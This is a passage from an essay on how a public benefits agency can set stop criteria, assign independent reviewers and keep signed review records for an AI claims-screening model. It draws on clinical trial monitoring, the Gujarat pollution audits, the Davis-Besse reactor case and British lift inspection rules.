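Some harms are too rare to assess with this arithmetic. After 1,000 cases without a serious error, the upper limit on the error rate is still about 0.3%, which would be intolerable if the error were fatal. Frontier AI companies, which worry about catastrophes that have never happened, mostly rely on arguments about risk without numerical thresholds.

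### False alarms from repeated looks

If nothing has changed, a 5% test gives a false alarm at one review in twenty on average. The agency holds four reviews a year. If each uses a fresh sample, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, in a year and about 46% over three years.

In a trial, each analysis includes all the earlier data, so the analyses are not independent. Five analyses with the usual cut-off of 1.96 give about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with about 23% for five separate samples. The chance is lower because results that looked normal last time will probably look similar after a few more patients.

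The Women's Health Initiative used O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, which keep the total chance of a false alarm at the chosen level by requiring much stronger evidence at the early looks. For five equally spaced looks and a total false-alarm chance of 5%, counting alarms in both directions, the z-score boundary at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k), which gives 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04.

Suppose the reviewers audit 1,600 claims in five batches of 320 and compare the running total of errors with the number expected at a 2% error rate. The boundary is then about 11.4 errors above the expected number after every batch.

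| Look | Claims so far | Errors expected at 2% | z-score boundary | Errors that cross it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 6.4 | 4.56 | 18 (5.6%) |
| 2 | 640 | 12.8 | 3.23 | 25 (3.9%) |
| 3 | 960 | 19.2 | 2.63 | 31 (3.2%) |
| 4 | 1,280 | 25.6 | 2.28 | 38 (3.0%) |
| 5 | 1,600 | 32.0 | 2.04 | 44 (2.8%) |

The counts are approximate, especially for the first batch, but they show how reviewers could end an audit early when a model is plainly failing and still avoid overreacting to an unlucky first batch.

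The stopping boundaries used in clinical trials suit a single audit better than a series of reviews over several years. A trial compares the same two treatments throughout and has a planned end. A model can go wrong in its third year, and reviewers who pooled the new errors with two good years of results might miss the problem. Each quarterly review therefore needs a fresh sample, and the agency has to accept some false alarms.

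How many false alarms to accept depends on what an alarm leads to. With 1,400 claims, a 5% test catches a rise from 2% to 3% in 80% of reviews, a 10% test in about 87%, and a 20% test in about 93%. Suppose, as before, that a fault starts once every two years, or eight quarterly reviews, and affects 100 extra people a month. Over those eight reviews, moving from a 5% test to a 10% test adds about 0.35 false alarms. It also adds about 7 percentage points to the chance of catching the fault one quarter sooner, which spares about 22 people on average. The looser test is worth it if a false alarm harms fewer than about 60 people.

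If an alarm requires every claim to be checked by hand for a month, it will probably delay far more than 60. If it only makes the reviewers audit more claims the following week, it harms nobody. A safety review should accept more false alarms when the response is mild and easy to reverse, or when a missed fault would cause severe or permanent harm. Similarly, FDA usually considers less proof necessary to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, but a committee may want firmer evidence of harm if the drug also seems to be working.

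The agency could therefore give the model a second audit before stopping it. It might audit 2,610 claims and let the model continue if the upper limit is below 3%. Otherwise, reviewers would audit another 2,610 within two weeks, and the agency would stop the model unless the upper limit for the combined sample was below 3%. This would prevent most healthy models from being stopped because of an unlucky first sample. It would also make bad models slightly more likely to pass. A model with a true rate of exactly 3% would pass about 8% of the time instead of 5%.

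Testing many groups or outcomes at once raises the chance of a false alarm, just as repeated testing does. If the reviewers test twenty groups of claimants at the 5% level, the tests are independent, and nothing is wrong in any group, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The hormone trial's statisticians dealt with this by dividing the permitted error among the seven outcomes other than breast cancer that they monitored for harm. The agency could do the same across its groups, or test only a few groups named in advance.

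### Criteria that need no statistics

The hormone trial also had rules that did not use boundaries. A woman who developed breast cancer or a blood clot in the lung had to stop taking the tablets permanently. Clinics also withheld the tablets from women who had not had their yearly mammogram and breast examination, even with no evidence of harm, because nobody could tell whether these women had been harmed without the examinations.

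The agency needs an equivalent rule for missing outcome data. If a software change stops caseworkers' decisions from reaching the database, the reviewers can't calculate an error rate, and under "stop if shown worse" the model could keep running indefinitely. A suitable rule would pause the model if more than, say, 5% of the held claims in the audit sample have no recorded outcome. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the missing claims are unlikely to be a random selection, and those still in the queue after three months may well be the ones that went most badly wrong.

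A lack of legal basis is a simpler reason to stop a system. If the law no longer allows the agency to screen claims automatically, or its permission to use another department's income records has expired, the model has to stop however accurate it is. Someone from the legal department can confirm at each review that the legal basis still exists, since reviewers are unlikely to raise the matter themselves if all their papers are about error rates.

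The agency should also apply its limit to groups of claimants, because an acceptable overall error rate can hide a high rate in one group. Suppose 600 of the month's 10,000 claims come from self-employed people and the model wrongly holds 36 of them, or 6%. If it wrongly holds 164 of the other 9,400, the overall rate is still 2%. The second checker can open every held claim in a group this small, which removes sampling uncertainty. The agency should set a minimum group size, since one error among 20 claimants is already 5%. It should also name the groups beforehand. Otherwise someone could keep searching until they found a group with a high error rate, or redraw a group until its rate was low.

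Human checks should have a separate stopping criterion. Reviewers can test whether caseworkers still catch the model's mistakes by adding 50 old claims, all known to have been wrongly held, to the caseworkers' queue. If caseworkers uphold more than five of these holds, the agency should pause automatic holding until it has found out why. The caseworkers shouldn't know which claims are planted, because they might check those more carefully.

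Finally, a criterion can be about benefit. Trial committees may recommend stopping for futility, when a drug is very unlikely to prove useful even if it does no harm. The Women's Health Initiative ended its trial of oestrogen alone in 2004 partly for this reason and partly because of an increased risk of stroke. The agency bought its model to clear a backlog of claims. It could decide now to stop using the model if the backlog stays below a certain number for two reviews in a row, unless someone makes a new case for keeping it.

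### What nobody foresaw

One objection is that no list of criteria can cover everything that might go wrong. The Women's Health Initiative hormone trial is an example, because its board's plan was badly designed for the first harm that appeared. The statisticians had assumed that hormones would take about three years to have their full effect on the heart, so their main test gave little weight to early differences. In August 1998, a trial in women who already had heart disease reported extra heart problems in the first year on the same hormones. The Initiative's own figures suggested a similar early effect, but its weighted test was poor at detecting it.

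The board then asked for unweighted tests as well. By early 2000, those tests put both heart disease and stroke beyond 1.96 in the direction of harm, but neither had crossed its stopping boundary. The board let the trial continue and had participants told about the risks in 2000 and again in 2001. In *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative*, the board's own account, Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues recall that the board spent several years deliberating over what to recommend.

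Someone who followed the original plan to the letter would have paid little attention to the early heart risk. The board noticed it and informed the women, a response between stopping and doing nothing. But women went on taking the tablets for two more years, and the final results confirmed the extra heart disease and strokes. The board arguably waited too long, but it is hard to argue that it would have done better without any boundaries, since a boundary fixed in advance eventually led it to recommend stopping.

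Calis and colleagues conclude that a charter should "avoid rigidity and legalism", because the people who write it can't anticipate every situation. Anderson and colleagues likewise treat the boundaries as guidelines for the board's judgement. Crossing one started a discussion, and the board still had to weigh all the evidence.

That is a good answer for a board of outsiders with no stake in the drug, but the agency's reviewers may be colleagues of the people who run the model. If they can overrule a criterion after seeing the result, they will end up arguing about the faulty data feed in March again. So the agency should let reviewers recommend a stop for a reason nobody foresaw, but not let them recommend continuing after a criterion has been crossed. To continue, the agency would need a waiver, which is a recorded permission to keep using a system that doesn't meet a requirement.

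The same asymmetry makes sense for changes to the criteria. Reviewers can add a test or tighten a limit at any time, as the hormone trial's board did with its unweighted tests. If a limit proves too strict, the agency can loosen it between reviews, but the new limit should apply only to claims the model has not yet screened.

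## Who reviews, and who can order a stop

A written limit works only if people apply it, and some of those people may want to keep the model. At the benefits agency, someone has to open held claims and record which holds were wrong. Someone has to judge whether that evidence meets the criteria, and someone has to decide whether the agency keeps using the model. The agency also needs someone to hear appeals from a manager who thinks a stop is a mistake or a reviewer who thinks the agency should have stopped using it.

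In a small agency, the manager who bought the model could easily also commission the audit, read it, decide to continue and answer any objections. This can go wrong even if everyone is honest. The checker might give the model the benefit of the doubt on a few borderline claims, the manager might read 2.9% as comfortably below 3%, and no one else would see either choice. Separating the roles ensures that someone else sees each choice. The drawback is that the people who run a system usually know it best, so reviewers should question them at length without giving them a vote.

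### Who pays for the evidence

Evidence gathered for a review can become unreliable when the party under review pays for it, as a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one.

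Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor it had to use. A central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), which was enough to cover the measurements. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit would usually cost, so some auditors probably never took all the readings. Staff from engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within about ten days. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

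Late in the second year, the researchers sent the same colleges to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors had put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found 19%. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

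The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at the comparison plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The average reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty comparison plants. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, citing those plants' bad records.

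The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. The regulator could also punish polluters, and in the year before the trial it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. An agency that copied the audit system but had nobody willing to act on the results would probably get more honest reports but few other benefits.

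At the benefits agency, the equivalent mistake would be to let the head of the claims office choose the second checkers and pay them from the claims budget, because the checkers would soon learn which answers got them hired again.

### Effective challenge

A review needs honest counts and competent people to interpret them. US bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. Under the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, these experts need the expertise to examine the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change.

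A reviewer can easily lack any one of these. A lawyer from another department may be senior and impartial but accept the provider's accuracy figures because they look technical. The head of claims has the knowledge and seniority but is not impartial, because they have a backlog to clear. A junior analyst may find a serious fault and write a good memo, but the head of claims may file it without acting on it. Standing is the hardest of these to see on an organisation chart. An agency could check for it by asking when its reviewers last changed something over a manager's objection.

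Under the guidance, the quality of a validation depends more on its rigour than on how the bank organises its risk management. This makes some sense, since a separate department can approve everything without reading it. But the Gujarat auditors worked for separate firms and still reported what their clients wanted, so independence also depends on who hires and pays the reviewers. The guidance does call attention to conflicts of interest between reporting lines.

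### Why the buyer shouldn't decide

People who start a project often stick with it after the evidence no longer supports it. Management researchers call this escalation of commitment. In controlled experiments reported in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997), senior executives who had to decide whether to withdraw a failing new product showed a strong bias towards keeping it.

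The researchers then tested five decision aids. Giving the executives better information did little to reduce the bias, and neither did asking them to commit to their own stopping rule at launch. The most effective aids were a stopping rule that someone else had set in advance and a new decision-maker brought in when the decision came. The new decision-maker worked slightly better, but no aid removed the bias completely.

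An agency may gain very little from writing stop criteria in advance if the manager who bought the model also writes them. Someone else should set the criteria, and a third person should decide whether to stop. Better information has only a small effect, so a better dashboard probably won't solve the problem.

The bias may be worse for a new kind of product. In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, Schmidt and Calantone asked managers to decide at each stage whether to continue a hypothetical project, either an innovative product or a modest improvement on an existing one. Managers tended to be more committed to the innovative projects, even when those projects were failing. They would probably be similarly committed to an agency's first AI model.

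These exercises were about commercial products, and a benefits office may behave differently. But a company that keeps a failing product loses its own money, while most of the harm from a faulty benefits model falls on claimants. Managers seem unlikely to find it easier to stop a failing system when other people bear the loss.

### Advising, refusing and switching off

A review body can have one of three kinds of power: to advise someone else, to refuse permission for the system to continue, or to switch the system off itself. In practice, these powers differ most clearly in what happens to the system when the body does nothing.

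| Power | If the body does nothing | Strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise on a stop | Use continues | Reviewers can speak frankly and need not run the office | The decision-maker ignores them |
| Refuse continuation | Use ends on the set date | The people who want the system must bring evidence | Reviewers sign under pressure as the date approaches |
| Switch the system off | Use continues until the body acts | It can act within hours | The step seems so drastic that nobody takes it |

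Advice can be enough when those who ignore it would face serious consequences. A data monitoring committee in a drug trial only makes recommendations, but a company that overruled one and harmed patients would have a great deal to explain. An internal memo to a benefits manager may not be enough, because the manager may never have to explain overruling it.

The power to refuse continuation suits a scheduled review best, because the system must then stop unless the board decides to renew its approval. Ethics boards for human research have this power. An agency also needs someone who can switch the system off between reviews, since a fault may appear the day after the board signs.

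The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a reactor to shut down, which looks like the strongest power on paper. It had used that power only once in 28 years, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors. That was in 1987, after the NRC found control room staff asleep on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. It nearly issued a second order in 2001.

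### Davis-Besse

In late 2000 and early 2001, operators of several US reactors found cracks in their nozzles, the tubes that carry control rods through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack ran all the way round a nozzle, the nozzle could shoot out and the reactor would lose cooling water. In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The reactor had to be off for the inspection, and FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant shut down to refuel on 30 March 2002.

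The NRC's staff thought that Davis-Besse very probably had cracks, because all six other reactors from the same manufacturer did, so they drafted an order to shut it down by 31 December. They based the order on the finding that FirstEnergy had not adequately justified running the plant any longer, and the NRC's lawyers had no legal objection. But before the NRC issued the order, one of its senior managers called FirstEnergy's president to ask what the company could offer instead (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2002, *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*).

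FirstEnergy offered to shut down the reactor on 16 February, six weeks earlier than it had planned. It also offered to run the reactor slightly cooler until then, at 598°F instead of 605°F, and to provide a dedicated control room operator to respond to an accident, among other measures. One NRC official later described the measures to GAO as "window dressing". After agreeing to the offer, the NRC learned that the "dedicated" operator would have other duties.

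On 28 November, about 12 to 16 NRC staff met and voted twice on the offer. In the first vote, they chose between the offer and the order, and three people wanted the order. For the second vote, the manager in charge asked whether they expected a nozzle to fail or another serious safety event to occur before 16 February. Everyone agreed that a failure was unlikely, and the NRC dropped the order.

The second question shifted the burden of proof from FirstEnergy to the NRC staff. The draft order was based on what the company had failed to show, but in the second vote the staff had to say whether they expected an accident within seven weeks. An engineer could easily answer no and still think the company hadn't made its case.

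The deadline was also hard to defend. Assistants to the NRC's commissioners asked why the plant would be safe on 31 December but not a few days later. The staff had no good answer, since they had chosen the date mainly to give operators five months to arrange inspections. Any review date has the same weakness, because nobody can show that a model becomes dangerous the day after its review is due. If reviewers have to justify the date each time it arrives, they will probably move it.

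Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February. The inspection found cracks in five of its 69 nozzles, roughly in line with the staff's predictions. In March, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the six-inch steel of the lid, about five inches long and four to five inches wide. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the cooling water. The lining wasn't designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge. The NRC didn't let the plant restart until March 2004.

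The inspector general concluded that the NRC appeared to have informally set an unreasonably high burden of "absolute proof of a safety problem" for shutting down a plant. But the regulations allowed the agency to act whenever it lacked reasonable assurance of safety. GAO called this a Catch-22, because the NRC needed proof of a leak to order a shutdown but couldn't get the proof without shutting the reactor down.

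The NRC's own risk estimate didn't clearly support the delay either. The NRC estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would cause a serious loss of cooling water, and about a 1 in 370 chance that such a loss would damage the reactor core. Multiplying the two gives an added risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 a year. Under the licence-change guidance it was using, the NRC would generally reject an added risk above 1 in 100,000 a year. NRC officials told GAO that they considered the risk acceptable because it would last only seven weeks, and that they had at times allowed much higher risks at other plants.

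Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, answered the inspector general on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003). He rejected the inspector general's findings that a shutdown order required absolute proof and that the company's finances had driven the decision. He said the expert staff had unanimously seen no significant safety concern in the delay, and the inspection had confirmed their predictions about the cracks. He thought it unfair to judge the decision by the corrosion, because nobody had known about it. The Commission did accept that the staff should have documented their reasons earlier.

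Meserve is right that the cavity doesn't prove the decision was reckless. The cavity had probably been growing for years, and a shutdown in December would have revealed it about seven weeks sooner but not prevented it. Correct predictions about the cracks only partly defend the decision, though, because one reason to inspect a reactor, or a benefits model, is to find faults that nobody has predicted. The case is better evidence of how a body with full legal power to order a stop can end up negotiating over the date.

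### The case against a strong veto

Stopping Davis-Besse would have had real drawbacks. FirstEnergy warned the NRC that a separate shutdown would be expensive, might affect the winter electricity supply in northwestern Ohio, and would expose inspectors to more radiation than an inspection during refuelling. One NRC engineer believed there were only two sets of the necessary equipment in the country, so the plant might have been shut down for six weeks waiting for one.

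Critics of a strong veto worry that reviewers don't bear the consequences of a stop. If people blame reviewers for missed faults but never for needless stops, reviewers will stop systems too often. Suppose stopping the agency's model for two weeks would delay 100 payments but give the agency time to repair any fault, while leaving a faulty model running until the next quarterly review would wrongly hold 300 extra claims. If a wrongful hold and a delayed payment do equal harm, stopping is better whenever the chance of a fault is above 100/300, or one in three. A reviewer who gave delayed payments only a tenth of their proper weight would stop the model whenever the chance was above one in thirty.

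Taking the veto away from reviewers is worse by the same arithmetic, because it gives the decision to someone with the opposite bias. A manager who gave the wrongly held claims a tenth of their proper weight would compare at most 30 with 100, and would never stop the model, even if it were certainly faulty. Even with no bias, the agency should sometimes stop a model that is probably sound.

An agency can keep cautious reviewers from stopping a model too readily while leaving them the power to stop it. It can include the payments a stop would delay in the evidence, so that reviewers have to consider them. It can limit their binding veto to criteria written in advance, and let them only pause the model for anything else. It can also record both kinds of mistake, stopping a model that should have kept running and failing to stop one that should not have. Gujarat's accuracy pay is a useful example,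 because auditors earned more for readings that matched the back-checks, whether those readings were high or low.

Experience at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests that officials may hesitate to use a drastic power. Staff told the inspector general that a shutdown order would give the operator a "black eye" and could shake confidence in the nuclear industry. Reviewers can more easily take smaller steps early, such as pausing the model for one group of claimants.

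Neither the NRC's single order in 28 years nor the Gujarat audits look like over-caution, but these cases are a biased sample. Investigators write long reports about a hole in a reactor lid, while hardly anyone investigates a shutdown when no fault is found. An agency that gives its reviewers a veto should therefore expect some needless stops and count them.

### Roles at the benefits agency

The benefits agency could divide the work as follows.

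| Role | Who | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Caseworkers from another office, chosen by lot and paid from a central budget | Open any file and question any member of staff |
| Judge evidence | A statistician, an experienced caseworker and a claimants' adviser, none of whom reports to the head of claims | Set the criteria, report whether the model meets them, and pause the model at any time |
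| Decide | A senior official who had no part in buying the model | Continue, restrict or stop, but not continue after the model has crossed a stop criterion |
| Hear appeals | The head of the agency | Overturn a decision or grant a waiver, with written reasons |

The caseworkers who gather evidence also need checking. If they open 260 held claims in an audit, an outside checker could re-examine 52 of them at random, the same 20% share as in Gujarat. The caseworkers should know that this will happen, but not which files the checker will open.

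The head of claims and the provider can give evidence and comment on the findings before the panel reports. They can't edit the report or choose the panel's members. A small agency may not have enough independent staff for this, but it could borrow a statistician from another public body and lend staff in return.

When the panel pauses the model between reviews, the senior official has five working days to confirm or lift the pause, and the model stays off in the meantime. The panel needs a reason for the pause but not proof, because it may be able to get proof only with the model off.

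The head of claims can appeal a stop, and the panel can appeal a decision to continue. The agency head should rule within ten working days. A stopped model stays stopped in the meantime, because otherwise an appeal would keep it running. If the agency head personally championed the model, the appeal should go to the ministry that supervises the agency.

A new senior official should also take over every year or two. Someone who has signed eight decisions to keep the model running has a reputation tied to it, much like the manager who bought it.

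## What the review record must contain

The review record is a signed and dated document that states what the reviewers examined, what they found, what the senior official decided and when the next review is due. When the official at the benefits agency stops the model, the people who carry out the decision and the next reviewers, three months later, will all rely on this record. British lift examiners have written similar records for decades, and one of their reports can take a lift out of use.

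### What a lift examiner writes down

The *Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998* (LOLER) cover cranes, hoists, workplace lifts and the slings and chains that attach loads to them. An employer must have a competent person examine the equipment every six or twelve months, or at the intervals in a written examination scheme, and again after any exceptional event that might have made it unsafe. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advises in *Thorough examinations and inspections of lifting equipment* that this person can be an employee but should not also do the routine maintenance, because they would then be assessing their own work.

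Schedule 1 of the regulations lists eleven items that the examiner's report must contain. The examiner identifies the equipment and its location, and gives the date of the last examination and the latest date for the next one. The examiner also states the safe working load, the most the equipment may lift. If that load depends on how the equipment is set up, the figure applies to the last configuration examined.

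The examiner then describes any defect that is or could become a danger to people, and the repair it needs. If a defect isn't a danger yet, the examiner must estimate when it could become one. The report ends with the examiner's name, qualifications and employer, the name of whoever signs it, and the date.

The examiner must also state that the equipment "would be safe to operate", but only "if such be the case". If it isn't safe, the examiner leaves the statement out, and a reader can't tell whether the omission is a warning or an oversight. The equivalent rule for power presses, which stamp and shape metal, avoids this problem. *Information to be contained in a report of a thorough examination* requires the examiner to state either that the press would be safe to operate or in what respects it would not be. An AI review record should follow the power press rule.

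LOLER also requires the examiner to tell the employer about a dangerous defect at once. The employer must then keep the equipment out of use until the defect is repaired. If the defect will only become dangerous later, the employer can use the equipment until the date in the report, but must have it repaired before using it after that. HSE's *Safe use of lifting equipment*, which contains the official code of practice, normally allows 28 days for the written report. The benefits agency should likewise pause a dangerous model as soon as the panel finds the fault, without waiting for the record.

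If a defect creates an existing or imminent risk of serious injury, the examiner must also send the report to the enforcing authority, usually HSE or the local council. HSE interprets "imminent" narrowly, to mean that the equipment could fail soon after someone starts using it again. Its example is a crane with structural damage to its jib, the arm that carries the load. This duty makes it much harder for an employer to file the report away and keep using the equipment. The benefits agency could adopt a similar duty by having the panel send any record of a failed stop criterion directly to the ministry that supervises the agency.

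In late 2025, HSE asked businesses for evidence on whether to loosen these rules, as part of a government effort to reduce regulatory burdens. On 29 September 2026 it announced in *Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulation (LOLER) Call for Evidence (CfE)* that the responses did not justify changing the law. This is only mild support for LOLER, because HSE was not measuring how many accidents the rules prevent.

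### The same fields for an AI system

Most of the items in a lift report have a fairly direct equivalent for an AI system.

| Lift examiner's report | AI review record |
|---|---|
| Equipment, employer and address | System, provider, deployer, version and settings |
| Safe working load | Permitted use and maximum volume |
| Date of the last examination and reason for this one | Date of the last review, reason for this one, and changes in between |
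| Details of any tests | Evidence, its cut-off date, and any evidence that is missing |
| Dangerous defects | Result against each stop criterion, overall and for each named group |
| Repairs required, and when a defect could become dangerous | Open actions, each with a deadline and a person responsible |
| "Safe to operate", if true | Decision and reasons |
| Examiner's name, qualifications and employer | Who gathered the evidence, who judged it, who disagreed and who decided |
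| Latest date for the next examination | Latest date for the next review |

A serial number is enough to identify a lift, but a provider can change a model overnight and keep its name. The agency therefore has to record the model's version, the score at which it holds a claim, and the data feeds it uses. The provider's documents can help. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, US federal agencies must require AI vendors to supply model and system cards, which describe how the vendor trained the system, what the vendor did about risks, and how the system scored in tests.

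The permitted use limits what an approval covers, much as a safe working load limits what a crane may lift. If reviewers approve a model for 10,000 housing claims a month, the approval doesn't cover disability claims, or 20,000 housing claims when there are only enough caseworkers to open the holds from 10,000. The entry should be specific. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2026), whose privacy rules require businesses to assess certain risky uses of personal data, doesn't accept generic purposes such as "to improve our services". It would accept a particular improvement, such as shorter waiting times for a named kind of request.

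The record should include both the period in which the model screened the claims and the cut-off date by which the checkers had to know the outcomes, because recent results are incomplete. A claim that the model held last week may still be waiting for the claimant's documents. If reviewers count such claims as correctly held, the figures will leave out the newest errors.

LOLER has no field for dissent because a single examiner makes the judgment. A panel's record needs that field, and the official should read any dissent before deciding. Similarly, for high-impact AI, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies to show the independent reviewer's comments to the official who accepts the risk at the time of the decision.

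### Three entries that make a stop possible

An organisation can fill in most of these fields and still keep using a faulty system. Suppose the benefits agency discusses the model at an ordinary board meeting, and the minutes read: "Members noted the quarterly performance report, including a wrongly-held rate of 3.5%, and asked for an update in due course." The minutes are accurate, but nobody has compared the rate with the limit, approved the model's continued use, or taken responsibility for any action. The model will keep screening claims because nobody has ordered it to be turned off.

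If the agency may run the model only with signed permission to continue that names a version, a use and an end date, writing "noted" in the record is not enough. Somebody must sign a decision to continue with a rate of 3.5%. California's rules have a similar requirement for new uses. The business must record whether it will go ahead, and someone with the authority to take part in that decision must review and approve the assessment.

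Each defect also needs a deadline with a consequence. In many organisations, an overdue action moves to the next meeting's list. Under LOLER, the employer has to stop using the equipment if it has not been repaired by the date in the report. The date should depend on when the defect will become dangerous, not on when the repair team is free. If the agency's wrongly-held rate is 2.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, it will reach the 3% limit in nine months, so a repair planned for next year's budget may come too late.

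Examiners at Zurich, an insurer that also inspects equipment, similarly separate the serious defects they must report to the authority from those they need not report. They set a repair date for serious defects that are not immediately dangerous.

The last entry is a list of earlier actions, each marked done or not done. Schedule 1 doesn't require this list, although HSE recommends that lifting equipment moving to another business come with evidence of whether earlier defects are still outstanding. The omission appears to matter. For *The Report of Thorough Examination as a Management Tool for Maintenance*, Dawson asked 400 lift examiners to fill in a form for each of the first three lifts they visited, and got back 159 usable forms. On 91 of those lifts (57%), the examiner found at least one maintenance problem that the previous report had already listed. Some of the problems remained even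 though a maintenance engineer had visited in the previous six weeks.

These were mostly less urgent problems, which owners had to fix as soon as was reasonably practicable, with no deadline. Dawson didn't collect data on the urgent defects that do carry deadlines, so the two groups can't be compared, and the study is only weak evidence about whether deadlines get repairs done. The examiners also volunteered, and only about 14% of the possible forms came back. The study is still decent evidence that owners often leave written findings alone for six months.

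Employers sometimes ignore more serious findings too. When HSE inspected Grantech, a Welsh maker of granite worktops, in 2018, it found that the company's lifting equipment had not had its six-monthly examinations on time. The examiners who did come kept reporting the same faults because the company never repaired them. A court fined it £30,000 (SHP, *Company failed to undertake safety checks*, 2019). If each report had begun with the unrepaired faults from the last one, anyone who opened the file would have seen the pattern, though Grantech's managers might well have ignored that too.

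HSE also wants examiners to report defects that someone repairs on the spot or just before the examination. In HSE's view, leaving them out disguises a potentially dangerous situation, because a business that finds its faults only when the examiner is due has a management problem. Likewise, if the agency's staff correct a data feed the week before a review, the reviewers should still record how long it was wrong and who noticed.

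Dawson also found the opposite problem. Many examiners filled their reports with remarks about a lift's general condition and put them in the section for safety defects, which led to arguments with owners and maintenance firms about what they had to fix. An AI review record can avoid this with a separate section for observations. If the reviewers think the caseworkers' screen is badly laid out, they can record it there so that nobody confuses it with a failed stop criterion.

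### A specimen record

The record below is for an invented review of the agency's model in October 2026. The agency has chosen to audit 1,600 claims, with no second audit before a stop. Under its main criterion, the model may continue only if the upper limit on the model's wrongly-held rate is below 3%.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Claims screening model, version 4.2. Holds claims that score 70 or more. Uses income, tenancy and identity feeds |
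| Permitted use | Housing support claims, up to 12,000 a month |
| Review | Quarterly review, due by 23 October 2026. Last review: 21 July 2026 |
| Changes since last review | The provider announced none. Of 3,000 stored claims with known answers, 41 now get a different result |
| Evidence | Random sample of 1,600 of the 30,000 claims screened from 1 July to 30 September, with outcomes known by 14 October. Checkers from another office opened all 160 held claims in the sample. An outside checker repeated 32 and disagreed on one |
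| Missing evidence | 4 of the 160 held claims have no outcome (2.5%, limit 5%). Counted as correctly held |
| Overall error rate | 56 wrongly held (3.5%). Upper limit 4.4%, must be below 3%. **Not met** |
| Self-employed claimants | 126 of 1,800 wrongly held (7.0%, limit 3%), from a check of every held claim. **Not met** |
| Claimants under 25 | 58 of 2,400 wrongly held (2.4%, limit 3%), from a check of every held claim. Met |
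| Human check | Caseworkers upheld 4 of 50 planted wrongful holds (limit 5). Met |
| Legal basis | Legal department confirmed on 12 October. Met |
| Earlier actions | Report on queue times, due 30 September: done. Second reader for held claims from self-employed people, due 31 August: **not done** |
| Open actions | Head of IT to get the provider's explanation of the 41 changed results by 6 November. Head of claims to reopen all current holds by 3 November |
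| Dissent | The panel's caseworker would stop holds only for self-employed claimants |
| Decision | **Use may not continue.** Automated holds stop at 17:00 on 20 October 2026 |
| Reasons | The model failed two criteria. Without self-employed claimants, the sample has 49 wrongful holds in 1,504 claims (3.3%, upper limit 4.1%), so a partial stop would not meet the overall criterion |
| Decided by | Deputy director (name and signature), 20 October 2026 |
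| Next review due | 20 January 2027 at the latest |

The exact wording of the criterion decides this case, because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep the model. With 56 wrongful holds in an audit of this size, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 2.8% to 4.4%, which is not precise enough to show that it is within the 3% limit, so the agency stops the model. If the record contained only "3.5%, limit 3%", the head of claims could fairly object that nobody had proved the model was over the limit, and a reader a year later wouldn't know why the objection failed.

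If all four claims with missing outcomes turn out to be wrongful holds, the count rises to 60, which is enough to show that the rate is above 3%. The reviewers counted these claims in the model's favour, which is fine here because the model failed anyway. In a closer case that choice could decide the result, so the reviewers need to record it.

The 41 changed results might explain the fault or have nothing to do with it. The provider may have changed the model without notice, or someone at the agency may have altered a setting. The record doesn't state a cause, because the agency doesn't have to know the cause before stopping the model.

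The panel's caseworker had a reasonable point, because self-employed claimants do have by far the worst error rate. The official answers the dissent with a calculation that anyone can check. If the caseworker is right about where the fault lies, the dissent will also be useful to whoever repairs the model.

The agency should put the decision and the next due date at the top of the page, although they come last in the table. Aberdeenshire Council's *Lift Report*, a blank form for examiners, has the dates of the last, current and next examinations near the top, just below the details that identify the lift. Anyone who picks up a completed form can quickly tell whether the examination is out of date.

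### Keeping, sharing and publishing the record

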